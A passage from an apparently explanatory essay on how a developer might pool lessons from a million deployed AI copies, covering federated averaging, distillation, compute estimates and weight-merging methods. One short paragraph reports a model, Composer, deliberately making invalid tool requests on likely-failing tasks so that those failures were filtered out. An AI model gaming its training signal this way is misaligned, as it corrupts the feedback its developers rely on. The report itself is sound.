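and sends w_new to every copy for the next round. A copy with twice as many examples has twice the influence. With one plain gradient step per round and equal numbers of examples, the result is the same as averaging the gradients. A larger H saves traffic but gives the copies more time to diverge. They return to common weights after each round, unlike finished models that a developer combines only once.

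Researchers at Google DeepMind improved on this with DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. It treats the average change as a gradient and applies it with momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. The latest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), divides the model into 24 pieces and synchronises one piece at each step while the learners (groups of chips that each train a full copy) keep working. Eight learners trained a model of five billion weights on a trillion tokens, using about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training. The model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. Results were similar at nine billion weights. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the system reached one training result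 more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation, because it spent less time waiting for data.

Other groups have trained larger models over slow connections. The newsletter Import AI (2025) described DiLoCoX, a variant used to train a model of 107 billion weights on clusters linked at one gigabit per second, about the speed of a good home connection. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model of 72 billion weights trained over the ordinary internet, with participation open to anyone with suitable hardware. The model performed about as well as centrally trained models of its size. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449*, it was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by about 20 participants, each supplying eight Nvidia B200 chips. The newsletter judged that the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was old-fashioned for 2026. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training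 over the internet scale* estimates that earlier internet projects used about a thousandth of the computation of centralised training.

Rounding the numbers in an update reduces traffic further. In simulations, *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) found that using five bits per number instead of the usual 16 raised the final error of a very small network by only 0.4%. A language model with 70 million weights tolerated a single bit per number early in training. But rounding errors can build up. Using four bits raised the small network's error by 1.8% after 40 rounds and by 86.2% after 640, because each site's weights moved further from the central ones. This increase disappeared when the central server applied the same rounded update that it sent to the sites.

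All of these learners were powerful machines training on general data. The projects solved the problem of moving updates between a few well-equipped sites, but pooling what a million copies learn in different jobs would take more than that.

### Distilling specialists into a general model

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) attributes the suggestion of a "hive mind" model to Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra. In Patel's account, the deployed agents could be quite specialised, each combining a common core of reasoning ability with the knowledge and skills for its own job.

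The suggestion leaves the details open, but a developer could carry it out as follows. Copies of one model first train in separate trades until each is a specialist. The developer then gathers tasks from every trade and gives them to the general model. While the general model writes an answer, the specialist for that trade works out how likely it would be to choose each possible next token. Training moves the general model's probabilities closer to the specialist's. For an answer of T tokens, the error to reduce is

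L = D_1 + D_2 + … + D_T,

where D_i measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are at token i. Researchers call this on-policy distillation, because the general model learns from answers it wrote itself. In a simpler version, the specialist writes the answers and the general model imitates them, but then it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

Distillation is still imitation, which Hinton considered slow. However, a model that distils another can see the probabilities of perhaps 100,000 possible tokens at each step, while an apprentice hears only the word the teacher chose. Distillation also works no matter how far the specialists' weights have moved apart, because the general model copies their behaviour instead of averaging their weights. But the developer must keep and run every specialist, which is manageable for a few hundred trades but not for a million personal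 versions.

Developers have used both methods with small numbers of specialists. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate models for fields such as mathematics, programming and search, and used their output to train its V3.2 model in 2025. The resulting model performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and more reinforcement learning closed the gap. Xiaomi used on-policy distillation from several teachers for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights. These specialists learned mainly in artificial practice environments. A specialist trained in a workplace would also learn the employer's local habits, and the general model would imitate those as faithfully as the skill.

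### Traffic and computation for a million copies

A worked example shows why records are usually the best thing to send. In it, a million copies each read and write a million tokens a day. The model has a trillion weights, but only a hundred billion are active for any one token, a common design that saves computation. These round numbers are realistic for a large model. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has two trillion weights, of which 288 billion are active.

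A token of text takes about four bytes, and a number in a gradient usually takes two. If each copy reports once a day, the traffic is as follows.

| What each copy sends | Per copy | A million copies |
|---|---|---|
| Text records | 4 megabytes | 4 terabytes |
| Adapter with a billion weights | 2 gigabytes | 2 petabytes |
| Full update at 5 bits per number | 0.6 terabytes | 0.6 exabytes |
| Full gradient at 16 bits per number | 2 terabytes | 2 exabytes |

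The full gradients would take up two exabytes, 500,000 times as much space as the records, which total four terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. Even at one bit per number, the updates would come to 125 petabytes a day. A copy that trained on its own records would also need hardware able to train a model with a trillion weights, which few offices have.

When the copies already run in the developer's data centres, as most do, each centre can pool its copies' records, compute one gradient for all of them and exchange only that gradient with the other centres. With 20 centres, each exchange requires sending 40 terabytes, whether there are a thousand copies or a million. Pooling records within each centre therefore works well with averaging updates across centres.

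Training on all the records needs a lot of computation, but not an impossible amount. To process one token, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active weight. One forward pass over the day's trillion tokens therefore takes

2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ operations.

Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how the error depends on each layer's output and on each weight. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, bringing the total to 6 × 10²³. The copies' work itself took roughly one forward pass, so training once on everything would take about three times as many operations as the work. The ratio is lower in chip time, because a copy writes one token after another and leaves much of the chip idle, whereas training can process a finished text in parallel.

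If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 17,000 chips could finish the pass in a day. A year of daily passes would take 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a fifth of the 10²⁷ that Greenblatt expected a single training run would soon use. Reinforcement learning would take more computation if the model had to make new attempts at each task. Still, neither the traffic nor the computation rules out central training at this scale, and the records and updates pose harder problems.

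### Drift between copies in different jobs

Federated averaging works best when all the copies learn from similar data. The bookkeeping and hospital copies do not, and training can pull the same weight in opposite directions. Suppose that the two copies' errors depend on a single weight w:

L_books = 9w² / 2 and L_rosters = (w − 10)² / 2.

When trained separately, the bookkeeping copy settles at w = 0 and the hospital copy at w = 10. Their average is 5, where the total error is 125. The best shared value is w = 1, because bookkeeping is much more sensitive to this weight, and the total error there is 45. Repeating the procedure doesn't help, because if both copies train to the end again, they return to 0 and 10 and the average is still 5. Frequent exchanges would avoid this, because the larger bookkeeping gradient would pull the shared weight towards 1 before the copies had moved apart. But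 they would also bring back much of the traffic that local training saves.

The large experiments provide little evidence about this kind of drift, because the learners in Decoupled DiLoCo drew on the same mixture of data. Even so, scores depended on how many learners' updates were combined at once. In a test with two kinds of chip, some learners ran faster than others. When the central server accepted an update as soon as one learner was ready, it usually combined only one learner's work at a time, and the average text score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 and the image score from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for more learners raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0. Copies in unrelated jobs would probably be harder to combine, but this experiment doesn't measure how much harder.

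A developer with access to the records can avoid drift by mixing bookkeeping and hospital examples in every batch, as in ordinary training. Drift is therefore mainly a problem for users who keep their data on their own systems.

### Records from an older model

Mixing the records does not keep them up to date. In reinforcement learning, a record shows how well the model that produced it behaved. Once training has changed the model, the record describes mistakes that it may no longer make and contains none of its new ones. In principle, the developer can correct for this by weighting each record by the ratio

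p_new(y) / p_old(y),

where the two probabilities are how likely the new and old models are to produce the recorded answer y. But the differences multiply over a long answer. If the new model makes each of 1,000 tokens just 1% more likely, the ratio is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and this single record can swamp thousands of others. Developers can cap the ratio, but then the correction is no longer exact. They also need the old model's probabilities, which ordinary chat logs do not contain.

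Training a model to imitate an older model's answers can make it much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to reproduce answers that OpenAI's older models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had given in conversations with users. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, and its math and coding score fell from 9.0 to 3.1. Their own method raised the AlpacaEval score to 46.1 on the same conversations, because it learned from the users' objections instead of copying the answers. A person's correction probably stays useful for longer than a model's attempt, since the right way to record a deposit, for example, does not depend on which version of the model got it wrong.

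The coding company Cursor deals with staleness by training its model, Composer, quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the training cycle. It starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards, training adjusts all the weights, and Cursor tests the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the model being trained. In a comparison run on live users, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

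Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, but in many jobs feedback takes longer. If a hospital needs a month to find out whether a roster worked, a developer on a five-hour cycle will have released 144 newer versions by then. Jackson and colleagues expect a milder form of this problem in coding, as agents take on longer tasks and hear from users less often. They also expect the feedback to be clearer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

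### Rewards on different scales

Another problem appears when one model learns from several jobs whose rewards are in different units. Suppose the bookkeeping copy gets a reward of 1 for a correct entry and 0 for a wrong one, while the hospital copy's reward is the number of overtime hours it saves. A correct and a wrong entry have advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, while a roster that saves 40 hours and one that saves none have advantages of +20 and −20. In a common batch, the hospital lessons would push the weights 40 times as hard because of this difference in units.

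The developer can divide each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards within its job, which turns both pairs into +1 and −1. This puts the advantages on the same scale but treats the two jobs as equally important. It also gives a trivial slip in one job the same weight as a dangerous error in another, if both are equally unusual. Someone has to decide how much bookkeeping skill is worth losing for better rosters, and they can't work that out from the records.

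Feedback in words avoids numerical scales, but users may want incompatible things. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model with a simulated user who had a fixed taste in writing style, then reversed that taste after 250 exchanges. The model soon switched to the new style. This is useful when a model serves one person, but a central model trained on feedback from users with opposite tastes at the same time would get conflicting lessons. Such preferences therefore belong in each user's notes or adapter.

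### Choosing which records to use

Most of a million copies' work will be routine, so the central model will learn little from it. If a model already gives the correct next token a probability of 0.99, training pushes that token's score up by only 0.01 units, compared with 0.8 when the probability is 0.2. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, if all 16 attempts at a task succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

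Developers therefore discard much of the data. Tencent's tool handled about 2.7 million requests a day, but Dong and colleagues used 50,000 samples for their main training, less than 2% of one day's requests. They chose a small fixed set partly to keep experiments fast. In a separate test on Python code, results were still improving as the data grew from 30,000 to 200,000 samples. The team also cut back on very short completions, such as closing brackets, and limited examples where the right response was to suggest nothing, because too many of those made the model passive.

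Kleine Buening and colleagues used conversations from a collection that keeps about 3% of a larger set, chosen for signs of feedback. This filtering clearly helped. With the same number of unfiltered conversations, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval instead of 2.6, and its math and coding score fell slightly, by 0.6, instead of rising by 1.5.

Filtering would also greatly reduce the computation in the million-copy example. If the filter kept 3% of the tokens, one training pass would take about 9% as many operations as a forward pass over all of them, plus whatever the filter needed. But a filter can also discard useful data. Dong and colleagues used fewer of the edits their model predicted least well, since these were often large pasted blocks. A rare and valuable lesson might be just as hard to predict, and such lessons are a main reason for having a large pool.

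The model may also learn to exploit the filter. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to open a file. Composer then learned to make such requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because the failure would not count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid requests as failures.

### Weekly, then daily training

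*AI 2027* describes weekly and later daily fine-tuning on real work. In a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo said that a clumsy version of this arrives in early 2027 in the scenario, and something more elegant by the middle of that year. His own forecast was more cautious. He gave a 50% chance of flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028, while Patel's date was 2032.

*AI 2027* puts less emphasis on ordinary work than the comment does. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain updates its model Agent-2 every day with data that the previous day's version produced. The passage lists synthetic data, recordings of paid workers solving long tasks, and reinforcement learning on games, coding and research. It does not mention customers' work, and OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 from the public, so most of the model's experience on the job would come from OpenBrain's own research.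 The daily updates are therefore mainly part of a research loop. A deployment loop would need to update the model just as often with records from thousands of outside workplaces.

Cursor's five-hour training cycle is faster than Kokotajlo's daily one, so frequent training is no longer speculative for a model that does one kind of work. A model that does every kind of work would be harder to release each day. Before each release, the developer must check that improving the model at one job, such as making rosters, has not made it worse at any other, such as bookkeeping. Cursor can check its model with a set of coding tests. Nobody has comparable tests for most office work, and a daily schedule leaves little time to learn about problems from users.

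### From one trade to many

Engineers already know how to do several parts of central training. Coding companies collect records, train on them and release the updated model to users. Averaging updates across a few well-connected sites works for models with billions of weights, and developers have combined a handful of specialist models through distillation. The traffic and computation for a million copies also look manageable, as long as the copies send records or share data centres.

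No developer has publicly shown that one model can keep improving from the records of thousands of unrelated jobs. Coding is an unusually favourable place to start because feedback arrives quickly, programs can be run, and edits are either kept or removed. A useful next experiment would compare one model trained on records from ten very different trades with ten models each trained on a single trade, over many releases. If the shared model kept up with the specialists in every trade, that would be much better evidence for Patel's second premise than another improvement in code completion.

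## Merging weights that were changed separately

A hospital may refuse to let its records leave the building but agree to let its copy train there and send back the changed weights. If a construction firm does the same, the developer has one model that is good at rosters and another that is good at bookkeeping, but none of the data they were trained on. Weight merging combines the two models by arithmetic on their weights. Merging takes very little computation, and the merged model needs no more computation to run than either original. The arithmetic is the same as in federated averaging, but these copies may have trained separately for months instead of one short round.

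### Why the starting point matters

Averaging two models can ruin both, even when they do exactly the same thing. Take a tiny network with two internal units that computes

f(x) = v_1 · r(u_1 x) + v_2 · r(u_2 x),

where r(z) is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Model A has u = (1, −1) and v = (1, −1). Its first unit responds to positive inputs and its second to negative ones, and the output always equals x. Model B has the same two units in the opposite order, with u = (−1, 1) and v = (−1, 1), so its output is also x. In the average of the two models every weight is zero, and so is every output.

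The order of the units doesn't affect what a network computes, and each training run from a new start produces an order by chance. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, list other changes that leave the output the same in transformers, the design behind current language models. For example, a transformer's internal signals can be rotated or rescaled if later layers undo the change. Researchers measure the damage from merging as a loss barrier, which is the highest error on the straight line between two sets of weights minus the average error at its two ends.

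The remedy is to rearrange the models so that they match before averaging them. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) reports that reordering units removed the barrier between large image-recognition networks, but not between narrow ones. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) added rotations and removed it between small image transformers. Li and Shen adjusted both models towards each other and brought the barrier close to zero for language models with 160 million weights, but small barriers remained at a billion weights and above. The two models had similar abilities in all these tests, so the results do not show that a bookkeeping model and a roster model would both keep their skills when merged.

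Copies of a single release avoid this problem because they begin with their units in the same order and fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained adapters for different subjects from one starting model. The barrier between the adapters grew with training but stayed moderate even at five times the best training length. The problem returns when the developer trains the next release from scratch. The old copies' changes were made for an arrangement of units that the new model does not share, so the developer would need records, notes or distillation to carry the lessons over.

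### Adding and subtracting lessons

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the change that a copy makes to its weights a name, the task vector:

τ_i = w_i − w_0,

where w_0 stands for the starting weights and w_i for the weights of copy i after fine-tuning. Averaging n copies gives

w_avg = w_0 + (τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_n) / n.

Adding their task vectors gives

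w_add = w_0 + λ (τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_n).

The developer chooses the multiplier λ by trying several values on test data. Setting it to 1/n gives the average again.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned an image model separately on eight tasks, from reading traffic signs to classifying satellite pictures. For each task, they subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned weights to get a "task vector". Adding two task vectors to the original model gave a single model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models. Adding all eight kept 91.2%. They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted that task vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with little loss of fluency. A developer who kept every copy's task vector might therefore be able to remove a bad lesson after merging it.

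It is not obvious why adding task vectors works in a network whose layers are far from linear. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) attribute it to weight disentanglement, meaning each task vector changes the model's behaviour on its own kind of input and has little effect on others. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) gives the related explanation that adding two vectors to a model produces internal features approximately equal to the sum of those produced by adding each vector alone.

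### How two useful changes cancel

Disentanglement is never complete, so the changes made in two copies can partly cancel when they are merged. Let a and b be two weights that start at zero. Suppose the model does bookkeeping correctly when 2a + b = 5 and rosters correctly when −2a + b = 5. Gradient training takes the bookkeeping copy to (2, 1) and the hospital copy to (−2, 1), and each then does its own job correctly. Adding their changes gives (0, 2), which makes both expressions equal 2 instead of 5. Averaging the changes gives (0, 1), which makes both equal 1.

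Each copy got four-fifths of its improvement from the change to a, and those changes cancelled. Training one model on both jobs would have found (0, 5), which is perfect for both. In this symmetrical example, the developer could reach the same point by setting λ to 2.5. A real model has many conflicts of different sizes, and no single value of λ can compensate for all of them.

The best-known method for such conflicts is TIES, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TIES-Merging*. It has three steps:

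1. In each task vector, keep the largest changes (typically the top 20%) and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the changes that have the same sign as the total, and ignore the zeros.

For a weight p, let S_p be the set of copies whose remaining change has the same sign as the total. The merged change is

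τ_p = (sum of τ_i,p over the copies i in S_p) / (number of copies in S_p),

and the developer adds λτ_p to the starting weight. If three copies change a weight by +4, +3 and −5, the total is +2, so TIES averages 4 and 3 and gets 3.5. A plain average would be about 0.67. The copy that needed −5 gets a change in the wrong direction, because TIES picks a winner for each weight and does not look for a solution that suits everyone.

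Yadav, Tam and colleagues tested TIES on T5-large, an older language model. Separate specialists scored 88.8 on average across a set of language tasks. Plain averaging scored 59.6, adding task vectors 73.3, and TIES 76.9. A single model trained on all the tasks' data scored 88.1. TIES thus beat the simpler merging methods but fell about 12 points short of the specialists, while central training fell short by less than one point. The share of weights with conflicting signs rose as the number of models increased from 2 to 11.

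### One lesson among many

The deployment loop would involve far more copies than that. Suppose n copies each learn an unrelated lesson, and their task vectors have equal length and lie at right angles to one another. Averaging the vectors shrinks each lesson to 1/n of its size, so half of each lesson remains with two copies and a millionth with a million copies.

Adding the vectors with λ = 1 keeps each lesson at full size but also adds the other n − 1 vectors, which act as interference. For vectors at right angles the squared lengths add up, so

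length of the interference = √((n − 1) r²) ≈ r√n.

With 100 copies, the interference is about 10 times as long as the lesson, and with a million copies it is about 1,000 times as long. Setting λ to 1/√n holds the interference at about r, but shrinks the lesson to 1/√n of its original length. The assumption of right angles is fairly realistic, since Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles, except when the tasks were similar, such as two that both involved reading digits. Length is only a rough guide to harm, because a long vector does little damage to bookkeeping if its changes affect only other kinds of input.

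Lessons that many copies have in common behave quite differently. Write each task vector as τ_i = c + d_i, where c is what every copy learned and d_i is particular to copy i. The average is

c + (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n) / n.

Averaging the weight changes from n copies preserves the part they all share. The parts specific to each copy, if unrelated, average to a change about 1/√n as long as one of them. If every office copy learns to ask about an unclear payment before posting it, the merged model will too. It will lose what one copy learned about its firm's odd invoice codes, which is welcome.

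Skills specific to one trade fall between these cases. If 1,000 of a million copies work on hospital rosters, a plain average keeps only a thousandth of what they all learned about rosters. Patel's second premise, that developers can combine what the copies learn, would then hold for general office skills but fail for the skills specific to most of the jobs that are supposed to make the model broad.

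### A complication with adapters

Copies are more likely to train adapters than full sets of weights, and the usual adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), needs care. It represents the change to a large matrix of weights as the product BA of two thin matrices, which have far fewer numbers to train. The correct average for two copies is

(B_1 A_1 + B_2 A_2) / 2.

If the developer instead averages the B matrices, averages the A matrices and multiplies the results, the outcome is

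(B_1 A_1 + B_1 A_2 + B_2 A_1 + B_2 A_2) / 4.

*PreLort* (2026) traces the difference to the cross terms, such as B_1 A_2, which multiply one copy's B by another copy's A. With single numbers in place of matrices, suppose one copy has B = 2 and A = 3, and the other has B = −2 and A = −3. Both have learned the same change, 6, but the averaged factors are both zero, so the merged change is zero. Copies that start from the same adapter rarely end up so far apart. Still, according to *CFLoRA* (2026), the error compounds over successive rounds and may grow when copies train for longer between merges.

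Averaging the products is exact, but the result no longer fits into thin matrices. The average of a thousand unrelated adapters of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) could need a rank of up to 16,000. In *FedEx-LoRA* (2024), the developer instead averages the factors, works out the error and adds it to the main weights, which stay fixed during the next round. The copies then continue with thin adapters, but each also needs the corrected main weights.

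### Tests with larger models and more of them

The first large test gave encouraging results for larger models. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) merged two to eight specialist versions of Google's PaLM-2, at sizes from one billion to 64 billion weights, and scored each merged model as a fraction of its specialists' performance. At eight billion weights, merging eight specialists instead of two cut the score from 0.66 to 0.39. When the specialists came from a version that had already learned to follow instructions, the score fell only from 0.91 to 0.86.

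Larger models generally merged better, and at 64 billion weights a plain average did about as well as TIES. On kinds of task that none of the specialists had trained on, a merge of more than six large instruction-following models outperformed a single model trained on all the specialists' data. Merging seems to have made the result more general by reducing the individual specialists' quirks.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, went on to build 10,866 merged models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, from up to nine specialists in mathematics, science and code. The average prediction error L after merging k specialists closely followed

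L(k) = L_∞ + A / (k + b).

L_∞ is the error that would remain no matter how many specialists the developer added, and A and b are constants fitted to the data. Merging five specialists gave about 85% of the improvement from merging nine, and merging six gave about 90%. The best achievable error was lower for larger models. The error followed the same curve in an extension to 16 specialists.

The theory behind the curve is consistent with the arithmetic of common and particular lessons. The limit L_∞ depends on the average of the task vectors, and A depends on how much they vary around it. Adding specialists brings the merged model closer to the average vector, but not past it. The average would change if the new specialists came from quite different fields, so the curve does not show that adding a specialist in a thousandth trade would be worthless. Wang, Gu and colleagues also found that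 scores on practical tests levelled off earlier than prediction error, in some cases after about three specialists.

This steady improvement is compatible with the falling scores for PaLM-2 because the two tests measured different things. Yadav, Vu and colleagues tested how much of each specialist's skill remained after merging. Wang, Gu and colleagues scored every merged model on all nine subjects, including those for which it had no specialist yet. A merged model can therefore cover more subjects while losing some of each specialist's skill.

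Methods that search for good combinations also soon stop improving as more adapters are added. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, tested two methods that try many ways of mixing adapters. With one method, the score on a mathematics test rose from 11.8 with two adapters to 15.8 with four, then slipped to 15.4 with ten. Its score on common-sense questions peaked at 71.1 with six. The researchers attribute the limit to correlation between the adapters, because one that resembles those already merged adds little. In their tests, merging a physics adapter with one from another science worked better than merging two from physics.

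The specialists in these experiments mostly had clearly separate subjects, whereas the jobs of deployed copies would overlap. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested something closer to deployed copies in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They took 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each of four models, with three to eight billion weights, merged different numbers of them, and ran 16 general tests on the results. The table shows the average change in score from the original model, in percentage points.

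| Method | 2 models | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding task vectors | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Iso-C gives equal strength to all the main directions of the combined change, which moved the weights much further from the original and damaged the model. The simplest method did best. A single fine-tuned version scored 1.11 points below the original on average, so merging 12 mostly worse models produced one slightly better than the original. This supports the idea that separate copies learn something of general value. But a gain of one point is very small, and the general tests could not show whether the merged model had kept the skills people had fine-tuned the 12 versions for.

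Kozodoi and colleagues examined how long copies should train before a merge. They used models of 0.8 billion to 4 billion weights, with specialists in mathematics, code, following instructions, several languages and safety. Simple averaging worked best when each specialist stopped at a quarter to three-quarters of its own best training length. When the specialists trained for five times that best length, the merged model lost 14 to 23 points. TIES worked best with specialists that had trained well past their best point, apparently because its first two steps remove much of the noise that extra training adds.

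The safety specialist is a good test of what happens to a skill that only one of the five models has. At four billion weights, the simply averaged model refused at most 25.5% of harmful requests, and only 6% when the specialists had trained longest. With TIES, the refusal rate reached 68.5%. Averaging weakened the safety training, as the 1/n rule predicts, while TIES kept much more of it because it ignores zeros and small changes.

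### Thirty people and their agents

All these specialists learned from prepared datasets. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi et al., September 2026) tests merging on agents that learned from people at work. Thirty people each did 20 tasks with an agent. Half were doctoral students in computer science, who summarized research papers, and the other half were people with experience in data analysis, who made charts. All the agents ran on the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

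A person could send the agent a message, change its plan, edit its draft, or correct the list of criteria for judging the work. After each round, another language model updated that list by turning the person's edits into pass-or-fail items, such as a word limit or a rule about colours. The agent's score was the share of the final criteria that its first draft met. It wrote that draft after learning from the person's earlier tasks but before receiving any feedback on the current one.

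For each kind of work, five people had an agent that learned by writing notes, five had one that trained an adapter, and five had one that did not learn. Training the adapter made the agent more likely to produce the person's final version and less likely to produce its own first draft. The table gives average scores in percent, and its last column is for the final version, after the person had helped.

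| How the agent learned | Work | No learning | After learning | With the person's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Writing | 81.7 | 85.4 | 89.5 |
| Notes | Charts | 77.0 | 86.9 | 95.0 |
| Adapter | Writing | 82.8 | 86.5 | 91.1 |
| Adapter | Charts | 69.0 | 81.1 | 93.8 |

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues report four statistically significant relative gains of 4.5% to 20.9%, although the largest is 17.5% when calculated from its scores. On 30 new tasks, the learners still scored 2.2 to 5.0 points higher than agents that had not learned. A single copy can therefore learn something lasting from only 20 tasks with one person, and in this study an adapter did at least as well as notes.

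The agents learned more from what people did than from what they said. In a separate comparison on charts, notes based on messages alone raised the score from 66.4% to 68.0%, while notes based on everything the person did raised it to 75.6%. On writing tasks, the agents picked up more than 70% of people's preferences about format and terminology, but only about 42% to 43% of their preferences about framing the problem or choosing the right level of detail, which depend more on judgement.

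The researchers then asked how much of this learning was personal. They counted a criterion as shared if it also appeared in more than 60% of the other people's lists for the same task. On average, 67.9% of a person's criteria for writing and 70.7% of those for charts were shared. Shared criteria included basing claims on figures, while personal ones included a liking for numbered points. Agents that had adapted to one person improved more on personal criteria (6.2 to 19.6 points) than on shared ones (0.3 to 8.8 points), perhaps because the original model already met most of the shared criteria.

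Finally, the team tried three ways of combining five people's agents into one. They had a language model merge the agents' notes into a single text, trained one adapter on everyone's data, and averaged the five separate adapters. The table shows each method's change in score on new tasks, in percentage points, compared with the original agent.

| Method | Writing: shared | Writing: personal | Writing: overall | Charts: shared | Charts: personal | Charts: overall |
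|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged notes | −4.4 | +1.3 | −2.7 | +2.9 | −0.5 | +1.1 |
| Pooled retraining | −4.7 | +3.5 | −2.3 | +3.6 | +2.7 | +3.3 |
| Averaged adapters | 0.0 | +3.2 | +1.0 | +3.6 | +1.8 | +3.1 |

Averaging adapters was the only method that helped overall in both kinds of work. This is surprising, since training on all the data clearly beat merging in the TIES experiments. Averaging did better here possibly because it makes every change smaller, so it did less harm to writing standards the model already met. Pooled retraining and merged notes both made the agent worse on the criteria that most writers shared, even though pooling is meant to improve performance on them.

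The merging results are much less certain than those for individual learning. Only five people per kind of work supplied the data, so a difference of one or two points between methods could easily be chance. They also gave feedback on an agent that never changed, and feedback on the agent's current mistakes might have been more useful. The study used one model, and a language model did the grading. It provides early evidence that a few people in the same occupation can slightly improve a shared agent, but it did not test whether bookkeepers, for example, can improve an agent for hospitals.

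### What it costs to keep copies different

A developer could postpone the problem by letting every copy keep its own weights, but that would be very expensive. When a chip writes text for many users at once, it reads the model's weights from memory and applies them to everyone's text in the same step. If m users share the weights, the cost of each token is roughly

the larger of R / m and C,

where R is the cost of reading the weights once and C is the cost of the calculations for one token. The cost per token falls as m grows, until m reaches R / C.

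In August 2026, Patel estimated that this point is above 2,400 simultaneous texts for a model like DeepSeek V3. One person with a private set of weights might pay 100 times as much per token, or more. The multiple is smaller than 2,400 because DeepSeek V3 uses only some of its weights for each token, so a chip serving one user can skip the rest. Patel inferred that large organisations, but not individuals, could afford their own continually updated weights.

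By this estimate, a million copies generating text at once would fill about 400 efficient batches. The developer could therefore run about 400 different full models at little extra cost, perhaps one per trade, but nowhere near a million. Patel's estimate applies only if what a company teaches its copy requires changing all the weights. If adapters or notes are enough, users can still share the main model. Adapters also give the model less to read than notes do. In the study by Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, agents with adapters took in 62.6% fewer tokens than agents with notes when writing and 88.3% fewer when making charts.

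High serving costs are a reason to return copies to common weights often. Frequent merging also keeps the result closer to that of central training, as in federated averaging, and repeated merges can recover some of what is lost when copies train separately for a long time. In the example with weights a and b, the first merge gave 1 where both jobs needed 5. If both copies continue from the merged weights, train fully and merge again, the result is 1.8, and after ten rounds it is about 4.5. Repeated merging works here because one pair of weights suits both jobs, unlike in the earlier example of drift.

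Frequent merging is still slow for rare skills. Suppose a share s of the copies practise a skill that depends on weights the others leave alone, and each of them masters it fully between merges. A plain average closes a fraction s of the remaining gap every time, so after t merges the common model has learned

1 − (1 − s)^t

of the skill. For the 1,000 roster copies among a million, s is 0.001, and it takes 693 merges to get halfway. With one merge a day, that is almost two years. A larger multiplier would speed this up at the price of more interference. A better plan is to average the roster copies with one another first, since they have the most in common, and then combine a few hundred trade models by distillation or by adding their task vectors. Even this second step would involve many times more models than the 16 in the largest of these tests.

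## What each additional copy adds

Even if a developer could combine a million copies' lessons without losing any, most of the copies might have learned the same things. In the December 2025 essay, Patel conceded that learning from deployment will probably bring diminishing returns. He expected each of the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal and the next thousand to learn less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He added that he would not be surprised if improvement followed a power law in the number of copies. Each tenfold increase in copies would then remove the same fraction of the remaining errors.

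A reader commented on the essay that this might be true of consulting but not of every job. The reader argued that AI research and physical work involve so many unusual cases that even the billionth copy would come across something important. A simple model can express both views and show that they are compatible.

### Common and rare situations

Suppose that work consists of separate situations, and that once any copy has met a situation, every copy can handle it. Rank the situations from the most common to the least, and let the one at rank k occur with probability

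p_k = c / k^a,

where c is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent a must be above 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more of the work consists of rare cases. The frequencies of words in a text follow roughly this pattern, which is known as Zipf's law.

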